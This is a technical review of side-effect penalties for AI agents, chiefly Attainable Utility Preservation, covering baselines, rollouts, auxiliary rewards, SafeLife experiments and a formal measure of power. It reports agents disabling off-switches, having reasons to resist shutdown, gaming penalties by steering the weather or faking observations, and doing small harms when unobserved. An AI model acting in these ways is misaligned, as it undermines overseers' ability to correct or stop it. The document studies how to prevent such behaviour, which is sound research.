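Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind got similar results on the main points when they combined several penalties, including AUP's, with each of the three baselines. Their agents learned by trial and error but had a perfect model of what the no-op does. With stepwise inaction, agents using AUP's measure scored close to the best possible in the sushi, vase and crate worlds. With the inaction baseline, agents whose penalty counted gains as well as losses put the vase back. The researchers tuned the penalty weight separately for each gridworld to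 get the highest hidden score, so these results show each design at its best setting.

Turner and colleagues' planner disabled the off-switch under the starting-state baseline, but every agent that Krakovna and colleagues tested with that baseline left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues attributed this to disabling being irreversible. They had no result for stepwise inaction in that world because their method of computing rollouts assumes that nothing happens by chance.

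### Harm that becomes the default

Stepwise inaction has a flaw that longer rollouts don't fix. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must leave the house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should open the door, step out and close it.

Let L be the penalty for a broken vase. When the agent opens the door, its rollout predicts that the wind will break the vase, so it receives a penalty of L. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, but AUP penalizes changes from the default outcome in either direction, so the agent receives a second penalty of L. The total penalty is therefore 2L if the agent closes the door and L if it leaves the door open.

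The agent's predictions are correct throughout this example. It is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whichever route it then takes, so the penalty can't influence its choice of route. Vika gives a version of this example with a car. Once the agent has accelerated, the default outcome is that it drives through a red light and hits a pedestrian, so braking counts as a deviation.

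The inaction baseline handles the door correctly because it keeps comparing the world with one in which the vase is whole. Vika proposes giving the agent the task reward for as long as the task stays done, so that it doesn't undo its work. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step the rescued vase is intact has no reason to put it back on the belt.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans object to preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent for the finished state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of that state, and many tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist shutdown, which is a serious drawback in a method meant to keep agents correctable. Lindner and his colleagues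 conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent undo the means it used without undoing the result.

Krakovna and colleagues showed that the inaction baseline can prevent interference. They rewarded agents for keeping future tasks possible, a method related to AUP. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with the inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with the inaction baseline. They did not test the door example.

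### When every action changes the future

Because the gridworlds were simple, a longer rollout could only reveal more of what mattered. In the real world, small differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Alice beats Bob in a very close election, partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a vote. But an agent that could predict the whole chain of events would find a large difference between making the breakfast and doing nothing.

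An agent that can see far ahead would predict that doing nothing, like any other action, leads to a distinct future, with its own weather and election result. Doing nothing has zero penalty only because AUP measures all other actions against it.

Poor prediction hides the problem. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 100 if next month's storm misses a harbor and 0 if it hits, and the storm has a 30% chance of hitting. An agent that can't forecast the storm values the goal at 70 whether it walks across the room or stands still, so walking has no penalty. Now suppose the agent can forecast the storm exactly, and walking disturbs the air enough to make the storm's outcome if the agent walks independent of its outcome if the agent stands still. The two outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the average penalty for walking is 42. Walking is as harmless as before, so the whole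 penalty comes from better prediction.

Lindner and colleagues also argue that all actions receive a heavy penalty in a chaotic environment, especially if the agent has something like a powerful physics engine. If designers lower the penalty weight until the agent acts again, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. This problem is worst when ordinary actions such as moving have far-reaching effects. If only firing a weapon has such effects, a heavy penalty on it does little harm.

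This objection applies most directly to penalties that compare states, because in a chaotic world no two actions lead to the same state. AUP instead compares attainable utilities, which can be equal in very different states. For a goal that rewards intact vases, the agent can attain about as much in a rainy future as in a sunny one, and breaking a vase lowers the attainable utility in both.

The reply depends on how much control the agent has. Suppose each of two actions leads to its own separate set of m states, and the agent can settle in whichever state it likes best. An auxiliary reward gives each state a random number between 0 and 1. The average difference between the best state in one set and the best in the other is

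2m / ((2m + 1)(m + 1))

With one state in each set, the difference is 0.33. With 10 states it is 0.087, and with 1,000 it is 0.001. An agent with many options can do almost equally well in either future, even though the two have no state in common. The storm is like the case m = 1, since the agent can predict it but can't do anything about it.

The penalty therefore applies to every action when an agent can foresee differences that matter to its auxiliary goals and can't make up for them later. Better prediction reveals more of these differences, while better planning lets the agent compensate for more of them. But an agent that can compensate for chance changes in the weather can often compensate for real damage too, so its penalty for that damage also shrinks, as it did for the robot that could replace the vase.

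### Limiting what the agent models

If accurate prediction causes the problem, designers could restrict what the agent models. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or even billions of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two futures with the same values for all these variables would count as the same. They add that an AI's limitations make this easier, because an agent that can't predict a chaotic outcome gives that outcome much the same probability whatever action it takes. This helps to separate the agent's accidental effects from its deliberate ones, but the advantage is lost when the agent has a strong world model.

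Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse variables are enough. The world remains just as sensitive to small disturbances, and some of the effects, such as changes in the weather, show up in coarse variables too. An advanced agent might also do better by changing how it represents the world, and then the designers would no longer choose the variables.

Limiting an agent's knowledge can also be dangerous, because an agent that can't detect a poisonous gas can't avoid releasing it. Designers could restrict only the model used to compute the penalty and let the agent plan with the full one, but then the agent would foresee effects that the penalty doesn't count. It could, for example, pursue its task by steering the weather without being penalized. Lindner and colleagues similarly oppose limits on prediction because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. They would rather improve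 how the penalty separates important effects from unimportant ones.

They also take up a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single futures, averaging over small disturbances that the agent did not cause. In the harbor example, the chance of a hit would be 30% whether or not the agent walked across the room, so the penalty would vanish. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty built on this idea. To apply it to AUP, an agent would have to compute its Q-values as if it were unsure of the exact state of the air, even when it wasn't. But the agent would then also escape the penalty for a single, carefully calculated push that sends the storm into the harbor, if the push works only from the exact conditions the agent has measured.

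In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give a reason not to average. Suppose a person walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. But an agent that always stopped the person and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would match the average. To avoid this, the agent has to compare its action with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so in the real world.

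### When doing nothing is harmful or impossible

Everything so far assumes that the agent can safely do nothing, but a self-driving car on a highway can't. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car will probably crash if its driver does nothing, and that measuring from the start doesn't help if the agent takes over while the car is already moving.

The rollouts that protect the off-switch make the driving case worse. A one-step comparison gives steering a small penalty, because an agent that does nothing for one moment can correct its course in the next. In a longer rollout, the agent never steers again and the car crashes. Suppose the crash would destroy 95% of the agent's auxiliary prospects. With the same scaling as in the off-switch example, each action that keeps the car on the road receives a penalty of about 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64. The two cases have the same mathematical form, since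 in both the agent loses nearly everything by doing nothing and can prevent the loss by acting. The designers want the agent to accept the shutdown and avoid the crash, but the penalty does not distinguish between them.

Comparing an action with doing nothing can also miss side effects when doing nothing leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

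Rollouts can also misjudge ordinary actions. An agent that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare for its landing, so a harmless jump looks harmful. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout instead. But if that policy is to disable the off-switch at the next opportunity, the agent will again find little difference between disabling it now and waiting.

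Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe course of action. In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. Their view suits an agent that joins a world able to run without it, but not an agent that is already driving a car, because a driver who lets go of the wheel causes the crash.

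One alternative replaces the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road. Someone would have to write such a policy for each kind of task, and Lindner and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy as the baseline, so that the agent would improve on ordinary behavior without departing far from it. He also liked comparing each future with the present state, but rejected this because an agent that is on now and could stay on would receive a large penalty for letting people switch it off.

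Armstrong and Levinstein don't need a no-op because they compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. A strong world model could in principle predict what happens after the gas blocks it. The model would also have to predict how people react to the failure, and Armstrong and Levinstein note that people would probably try to turn the AI on again.

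## Random and structured auxiliary rewards

A penalty only captures damage that affects at least one of its auxiliary goals. The workshop robot was penalized for toppling the vase because one of its two goals required an intact vase. If both goals had involved the workbench, it would not have been penalized for yanking the cable. Designers can choose the goals carefully, or they can draw them at random and hope that serious damage affects almost any goal. The choice also determines how hard the Q-values are to compute, and better planning helps much more with some kinds of reward than with others.

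### How designers make the rewards

In their 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state an independent random number between 0 and 1 as its reward. This treats all differences between states alike, so removing a person from the grid changes the reward no more, on average, than moving a crate by one square.

When auxiliary rewards are random, the reward in one state does not help predict the reward in another, so an agent has to learn these values state by state. This works in a world with a few dozen states, but the game SafeLife has billions, and Turner and colleagues expected the same approach to need an extreme amount of experience there.

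A strong planner that knew all the numbers could skip this learning, but the penalty would then lose most of its sensitivity. Suppose the agent can settle in any of m states, and ignore the time it takes to get there. The best of m random numbers averages m / (m + 1). The table shows what happens to that average when an action puts half of the states permanently out of reach. (This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result.)

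| States within reach | Best reward before | Best reward after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9980 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.0000001% |

In a large world, a good planner can nearly always find another state worth almost 1. The penalty is therefore large only when the agent loses nearly all its options, as in a shutdown that leaves every reward at zero.

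A reward can also depend on what the agent sees. To make a random projection, Turner and colleagues shrank the SafeLife screen to a coarse grid of brightness values, gave each patch a random weight between 0 and 1, and used the weighted sum as the reward. Since no weight is negative, any two projections respond similarly to the overall brightness of the screen. If 100 patches each brighten by one unit, the reward rises by about 50, give or take 3. If a single bright object moves from one patch to another, the reward changes by a third of a unit on average, up or down depending on the weights.

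Similar screens give similar rewards, so a neural network can estimate the Q-values without the agent visiting every state. For a strong planner, the Q-value would measure how bright it could make the screen. Destroying one bright pattern would then change the Q-value little if the agent could easily draw another.

The auxiliary reward can also be learned instead of computed with random weights. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a screen into a single number and a decoder tries to redraw the screen from that number. They used the number as the auxiliary reward. Nobody chooses what the number represents, but it has to carry information that helps distinguish screens, so it varies with the scene in a more orderly way than a random projection does.

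The encoder can still miss details that matter to people. One reader of Turner's summary pointed out that the encoder would probably not register one person's death in a crowded world. Better planning can't fix this, because the detail never enters the reward. A strong planner might also find screens unlike any in the encoder's training data, and the encoder's output for them could be extreme for no good reason. The Q-value would then measure the agent's ability to produce odd screens.

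Designers can also base auxiliary rewards on specific tasks instead of choosing them at random. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. When the agent later gets a more ambitious job, it keeps the Q-values from those tasks, so it is penalized for modifying vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment. The size of each penalty depends on how much the event matters to the earlier tasks. Designers don't have to list the side effects, but they have to think of the tasks, and the agent isn't penalized for damage unrelated to any of them.

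Learning the Q-values for such a goal takes as much work as learning the task. A strong planner could compute them from its model instead, and it would recognize more events as relevant, such as a small leak that will ruin the clean floor next month. It would also find more substitutes, as the robot did when it worked out how to make a new vase.

The simplest auxiliary reward is the survival reward from the off-switch example, which gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes this as a direct measure of the agent's power. Turner argued in the comments that the ability to survive seems to track the agent's resources and other signs of power. The reward is easy to write down, but its Q-values are harder to work out because they depend on when people will decide to switch the agent off.

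Bare survival has nothing to do with vases, so breaking one has no penalty unless it changes the chance of a shutdown. Suppose that chance is q at every step. The agent's attainable utility is then

1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.996 and q = 0.001, this comes to 200. An action that halves the risk raises it to 222, a change of 11%, so the gain in power shows up in the penalty. But a very capable agent may already be able to keep itself running with a risk of only 0.00001 per step, and halving that risk changes its attainable utility by only about 0.1%. Survival therefore works best as a proxy for power while the agent is still vulnerable. Once the agent can protect itself, a long rollout restores the difference only if people would switch off the passive agent in that time.

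### The 2018 argument for random goals

Random goals require the least work from designers, but in 2018 Turner suggested them only for advanced agents. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that near-term agents need goals related to their surroundings, such as cleaning or stacking pallets on a factory floor.

For an advanced agent, a random set of auxiliary rewards could be enough because most goals draw on the same resources. Turner theorized that power helps such an agent achieve any goal, so the content of the goals hardly matters and a random goal measures power as well as any other.

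The theory also explains why Turner expected AUP to work better in more intelligent agents. An agent that doesn't know what money can buy will not see that an empty bank account makes a goal about paint harder to achieve.

Only some goals work as auxiliary goals. The 2018 post divides all computable goals into three groups. Some give the same score whatever happens, some change their score arbitrarily after one particular history, and the rest give better scores to an agent that puts in more effort. Turner expected this last group to make the penalty track resources.

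The post also proves that an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other goal. But the theorem covers all computable goals, and a designer can use only a finite sample, which may leave out the affected goal. One commenter showed that even an infinite set of auxiliary goals can fail. If every auxiliary goal rewards some mixture of intact vases and intact flowerpots, and all the vases and flowerpots are already broken beyond repair, then every auxiliary Q-value is zero whatever the agent does, so no action has a penalty.

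Turner agreed that the theorem did not cover such sets but gave informal reasons to expect that finite sets would still work in practice. He argued that taking over the world would use up resources, affect many other goals and change the chance that people shut the agent down. These reasons apply more to seeking power than to minor side effects such as breaking a vase.

Another critic on LessWrong argued that most random goals in the real world would favor particular arrangements of air molecules, so differences that nobody cares about would dominate the penalty. (This objection doesn't apply to survival, which isn't a random goal.) Turner replied that the 2018 goals score what the agent observes, not the state of the world, so the arrangement of the molecules would not by itself influence the agent.

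*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a different way for a strong planner to exploit goals about observations. The agent could build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and displays the observations that this goal rewards. Its attainable utilities would then stay the same while it changed the world however it liked. Turner proposed blocking such plans with a separate check called intent verification, which penalizes any action that doesn't directly advance the agent's task. This may work, but adding the check means giving up the hope that random goals alone are enough.

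Random goals also contain no information about what people value. If the agent empties a bucket of water, the effect on a random goal is the same whether the water came from a tap or has sentimental value to someone. The 2018 post offers a partial answer. If people would shut the agent down for emptying the treasured bucket, emptying it affects every auxiliary goal, and an agent with a good model of people would foresee that. The same post concedes that the agent might still do small bad things when it was practically sure no one would find out. Better prediction also helps the agent recognize those occasions.

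### Five random rewards in a gridworld

The first evidence on random goals came from the 2019 gridworlds, where Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards for the model-free agent and found that five were enough. They argued that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one resembled "don't have side effects".

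Five goals can be enough without any of them resembling that rule. A goal helps as long as the damage puts something it rewards out of reach. Suppose an action permanently removes a fraction f of the reachable states. A random reward has its best state among the lost ones with probability f, so the chance that at least one of N rewards loses its best state is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose each auxiliary reward is for reaching one state chosen at random. If an action removes half of the states, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five rewards is for a removed state. If it removes 1%, the chance is 5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 rewards.

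Options, the gridworld with the crate, is the one Turner and colleagues later described as needing about five rewards. Once the crate is stuck in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state with the crate elsewhere, and those states make up a large share of such a small world. The result therefore supports the idea that a large irreversible loss affects most goals. It is weaker evidence about losses that are small by the agent's measure but serious for humans, and a world with more states contains many more of these losses.

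### One learned reward in SafeLife

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, and simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. In SafeLife, cells next to the agent don't appear or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking up to it. The agent sees a 25-by-25 window of cells and can move, create or destroy a cell beside it, or do nothing.

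The levels contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the task reward. A hidden side-effect score, computed at the end of an episode, is the Wasserstein distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have resulted if the level had run without the agent. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing a pattern adds about 4.

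Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent earns reward for maintaining gray cells in blue areas. Append-still has more green cells for the agent to disturb, and append-spawn includes devices that produce yellow cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

They compared five agents. Two trained without a penalty, one with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The other three trained with PPO on a penalized reward. One AUP agent used the learned encoding as its only auxiliary reward, and another used a random projection. The last, called Naive, was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value.

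The encoder agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect screens for the autoencoder, then spent a million steps learning Q-values for the encoder's output. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the AUP reward with those Q-values frozen, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The agent compared each action with a single idle step and had no world model to look further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counted for about 5% as much as an immediate one, although episodes often ran for hundreds of steps.

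The table compares the two AUP agents with the plain PPO agent.

| Task | Encoder: side effects | Encoder: task reward | Random projection: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% of PPO's | higher | slightly lower than PPO's |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's | 52% |
| append-still | 63% | lower | slightly worse than the encoder's |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about equal | about equal to PPO's |

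These results were strong for their time, since earlier tests of AUP had used worlds with only a few dozen states, but they were uneven. On append-still, the encoder agent took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO, and earned less reward. In a later summary, Turner and colleagues listed as an open question why the method did so much better on append-spawn than on the seemingly easier prune-still-easy.

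Naive is a useful comparison because it needs no auxiliary goals. It caused fewer side effects than the encoder agent on append-still and prune-still-easy, though it earned less reward. In levels where little moves by itself, counting changed cells comes close to counting disturbed green cells. On append-spawn, where cells keep changing regardless of what the agent does, Naive wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

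AUP should have an advantage over Naive when a change is easy to undo, such as moving a crate that the agent can move back. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from one state to another, and back, in at most k steps each way, then the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

For k = 5 and γ = 0.97, this limit is 4.7, while a permanent loss can reach 33.3. The limit applies to true attainable utilities, which a strong planner would come close to, but learned estimates like those in SafeLife can exceed it.

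The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, usually a set of eight. The benefit shrank when the levels varied more. In a second experiment on append-still-easy, where every episode took place in a new level, PPO had a side-effect score of 5.04 and a reward of 32.1, while the encoder agent had a side-effect score of 3.93 and a reward of 26.1. With an encoding of 16 numbers, the encoder agent's reward rose to 32.0 and its side-effect score was 3.95. That score is 22% lower than PPO's, a much smaller reduction than the 72% in the main comparison.

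A reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues asked whether longer training might teach the agent to satisfy its one auxiliary reward while causing more side effects. In three further runs, continued to 15 million steps, the side-effect score fell by 12% to 53% on three tasks and rose by 17% on append-spawn. This is mildly reassuring, but training the same kind of policy for longer is a much weaker test than using a planner that searches for gaps in the penalty.

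### Why one reward worked and eight did not

The second experiment also varied the number of auxiliary rewards. Adding more ruined task performance in SafeLife, whereas in the gridworlds it had reduced side effects without hurting performance. The table shows averages over the last 100 episodes on append-still-easy, with eight training levels and a one-number encoding.

| Auxiliary rewards | Side-effect score | Task reward |
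|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With four rewards, the agent lost more than two thirds of its task reward and still caused nearly as many side effects as PPO. With eight, it caused few side effects but achieved almost nothing. (With one reward, it had 52% of PPO's side effects here and 27.8% in the main comparison, which used a different set of levels. Turner and colleagues reported large differences between sets.)

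When the encoding has only one number, Turner and colleagues use that number as the auxiliary reward, so all eight rewards were the same. Only the Q-networks differed, since they trained one for each reward. If the networks had been accurate, they would have agreed, and averaging eight equal penalties would have given the same result as using one. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether a varied set of goals would paralyze an agent. It probably came from the way the agents learned or used the values.

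Turner and colleagues wrote that the results for four and eight rewards surprised them, but they didn't explain them. They did discuss poorly learned values when considering the size of the encoding. Larger encodings usually made side effects worse. With 16 training levels, the side-effect score rose from 2.89 with a one-number encoding to 4.25 with sixteen numbers, slightly below PPO's 4.45. Their training data showed that agents had more trouble learning rewards built from larger encodings, which presumably made the Q-values less accurate. A reviewer objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer auxiliary reward from that of bad estimates.

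Bad estimates could also have contributed to the collapse with eight rewards. With one network, the false penalty caused by random errors varies a lot between actions. If the errors are normally distributed, about 6% of harmless actions have a false penalty less than a tenth of the average, and the agent can learn to favor them. Averaging the penalty over eight networks with independent errors leaves almost no actions with such a small false penalty, so doing nothing becomes the only reliable way to avoid it.

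This conjecture is untested, and it doesn't explain why the agent with four rewards disturbed more green cells than the agent with two. An overly heavy penalty doesn't explain that either, since raising the penalty weight steadily lowered the side-effect score. If estimation errors caused the extra disturbance, a strong planner would remove it, because eight exact calculations of the same Q-value give the same answer.

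Better planning would not fix a poor encoding. When Turner and colleagues trained on more levels with a one-number encoding, the task reward fell, and they suspected that a single number could not represent so many levels well. A planner could exactly compute the attainable utility of a reward based on such an encoding and still produce a penalty that has little to do with the green patterns.

Turner and colleagues suggested that the good result with one auxiliary reward might be due to the penalty acting as reward shaping, an extra signal that helps an agent learn its task faster. The encoder agent began training on its task 1.1 million steps late, yet on append-still-easy it matched PPO by step 2.5 million and overtook it by step 2.8 million. Shaping would be an odd explanation, since designers normally need to know the task to build a useful shaping signal, and the encoder's output had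 no deliberate connection to the task.

This benefit would vanish with perfect planning. An agent that maximizes the task reward already earns as much of it as possible, so a penalty can only reduce that amount or leave it unchanged. The 111% on append-spawn was possible only because PPO had not found the best policy. A designer who hopes to make a strong planner safe without reducing its performance can't rely on that figure.

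The other explanation was that attainable utilities for different goals are strongly correlated. If destroying a pattern lowers the value of most goals, it will probably lower the value of any one of them, so a single reward is enough. This is a milder version of the 2018 argument. One of Turner and colleagues' reviewers objected that it conflates the choice of auxiliary reward with the choice of a particular harmful action.

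The experiments only partly support the idea. The random projection cut side effects by about half on append-spawn but did little on prune-still-easy. When Turner and colleagues used the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward, it did no better than no penalty. So the choice of goal mattered a great deal. Correlation also doesn't explain the collapse with eight rewards, because adding goals that agree with the first should change nothing.

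Unlike estimation errors and reward shaping, correlation between goals doesn't depend on the agent performing poorly. But better planning could change which events affect the goals in the same way. An agent that can rebuild a green pattern, as the workshop robot could replace the vase, loses almost no attainable utility by destroying one. Its attainable utility for different goals would still fall together if it were about to be switched off or lose most of its resources, so the correlation would survive mainly for changes in the agent's own power.

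## Whether auxiliary values add up to a measure of power

In 2018, Turner argued for using random goals on the assumption that an agent's ability to achieve arbitrary goals shows how much power it has. He and several co-authors later defined power mathematically, so this assumption can be checked. Averaged auxiliary values converge to power as they define it, but the AUP penalty converges to a different quantity, which also changes when an agent trades some abilities for others.

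### A formal definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Attainable utility measures the ability to achieve one goal, so its average over a distribution of goals is a natural measure of power. They adjust this average in two ways and write the result in capitals:

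POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V_R(s) is the attainable utility of goal R from state s, and R(s) is the immediate reward for being in s. POWER excludes R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ) / γ, turns the total into an average reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

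In the simplest case, the agent can reach any of n states in one step and stay in whichever it chooses. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best state and stays there, so POWER is the average of the highest of n random numbers. The highest number is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ, so its density is n·xⁿ⁻¹ and its average is

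POWER = ∫₀¹ x · n·xⁿ⁻¹ dx = n / (n + 1)

One reachable outcome gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3 and ten give 10/11. As the number of outcomes grows, POWER approaches 1 and the differences between values shrink, which becomes a problem for AUP in large worlds. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, but it still has a POWER of 1/2 because a random reward for that state averages 1/2.

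POWER also depends on how freely the agent can use its options. Turner and colleagues describe a room with two states. If the agent can stay in either, its POWER is 2/3. If it can stay in the first but has to leave the second as soon as it arrives, it can collect the second state's reward only every other step, even when that reward is higher. Its POWER in the first state is then (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

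POWER averages an agent's ability over many goals, so it gives little weight to an ability that serves only a few. A reader of later work on POWER asked why anyone should average over goals. A machine that is superb at making paperclips and useless for everything else would have a low score, though most people would call it powerful. When all goals count equally, an ability that serves one goal in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to POWER. A random set of auxiliary goals would probably include none that the ability serves.

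### What averaged auxiliary values converge to

An AUP agent already has nearly everything it needs to estimate POWER. For each auxiliary reward R, V_R(s) is the highest Q-value in state s. The agent can subtract the immediate reward from V_R(s), multiply by (1 − γ) / γ, and average the results over its N auxiliary rewards. If the Q-values are exact and the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, this average approaches POWER for that distribution as N grows.

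A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2Nε²)

To guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the agent would need 738 rewards. Far fewer are usually enough, because an agent with many options can do well at almost any goal. With ten outcomes in reach, the best of them has a standard deviation of only 0.083, so an average over 30 rewards, the default in the 2019 gridworlds, has a typical error of about 0.015. (These figures are illustrative calculations, not published results.)

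An agent that fails to find the best plans has inaccurate Q-values, so it will underestimate its POWER however many goals it averages over. Better planning removes this error, so auxiliary values should add up to a more accurate measure of POWER for stronger agents.

The result still depends on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution contains only a reward for being in the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest POWER. Auxiliary values for structured rewards likewise measure how well the agent can achieve the goals its designers chose. The SafeLife agent with one learned reward estimated how well it could raise its encoder's single output, and sampling could not turn that estimate into a general measure of power.

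### Why the penalty converges to something else

AUP compares an action with doing nothing separately for each goal, takes the absolute value, and only then averages. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives the name "attainable utility distance" to the quantity that this procedure estimates:

distance = average over R of |V_R after the action − V_R after doing nothing|

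If chance affects what happens next, each V_R is itself an average over the possible next states. To measure a change in power, one would instead average the V_R first and then take the difference. Since gains and losses can cancel in an average, Turner proves that

distance ≥ |average V_R after the action − average V_R after doing nothing|

So average ability can change a lot only if the distance is large, and even then it may not change at all.

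Suppose doing nothing leaves ten outcomes within reach, and an action replaces them with ten different ones. POWER is 10/11 either way. For any particular reward, though, the best of the old ten and the best of the new ten will usually differ, as they did for an agent facing two separate futures. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger number minus their sum. Here the larger number is the best of all twenty outcomes, which averages 20/21, so the average gap is

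2 × 20/21 − 10/11 − 10/11 = 20/231 ≈ 0.087

The same method works for other changes. The table assumes that doing nothing keeps ten outcomes within reach, and it ignores the time the agent needs to get to them. (These too are illustrative calculations.)

| Outcomes within reach after the action | Change in POWER | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different ones | 0 | 0.087 |
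| Five of the ten and five different ones | 0 | 0.057 |
| Five of the ten | −0.076 | 0.076 |
| The same ten and ten more | +0.043 | 0.043 |
| One different outcome | −0.409 | 0.424 |

When an action only adds or only removes options, it doesn't help some goals while hurting others, so the two measures have the same size. They differ when some goals gain and others lose. AUP would even penalize replacing ten outcomes with ten entirely different ones more than losing five.

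This extra sensitivity is useful because the designers' correct goal is one particular goal, and an agent can lose the ability to achieve it while keeping its average ability. For example, a factory robot might trade away the only machine that can make its owner's product for another machine of equal general use. The robot's POWER would stay the same, but it could no longer make the product. A penalty on changes in POWER would allow this trade. It would also let an agent offset any amount of damage by acquiring new abilities elsewhere. AUP penalizes the loss and the gain separately, so they can't cancel out. But this means AUP also penalizes harmless exchanges. For example, it would penalize an agent for walking across a room if the agent could forecast that doing so would change the path of a storm.

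The penalty still doesn't distinguish losses that matter from losses that don't. Two actions can each leave the agent with only part of what it could reach by doing nothing. If the two parts have the same structure and no states in common, Turner proves that both actions are equally distant from doing nothing in the far-sighted limit, where γ approaches 1, provided rewards have the same distribution in every state. This holds even if one part contains only worlds with the owner's product and the other only worlds without it.

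### Power at short and long horizons

Researchers have computed POWER in gridworlds by drawing random rewards for the cells and working out the best policy for each draw. On a three-by-three grid, an agent has more POWER in the center than in a corner. In a maze, the pattern depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.01, only the next step matters, so all junctions have about the same POWER, corridors have less and dead ends have the least.

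At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. A junction within seven steps of every other cell now has more POWER than one at least ten steps from the far corner, though both offer the same number of immediate moves. The same shift from local junctions to central positions occurred in a larger, irregular 220-cell grid.

The published maps use a separate color scale for each value of γ, so they show which cells have the most POWER but not how much the cells differ. For the three-by-three grid, the differences are easy to work out at the extremes of γ. When γ is close to 0, only the cells within one move count. Including the cell it is in, the agent can reach three cells from a corner and five from the center, so POWER is 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the center. When γ is close to 1, the agent can walk to the best of the nine cells from anywhere, so every cell has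 a POWER of about 9/10.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighboring cells in the maze therefore differ by at most 0.01.

Foresight also makes real gains in power look smaller. Turner gives a formula for an agent that must pass through ℓ steps without any choice before its options open up. With independent uniform rewards, it is

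POWER at the start = (1 − γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end

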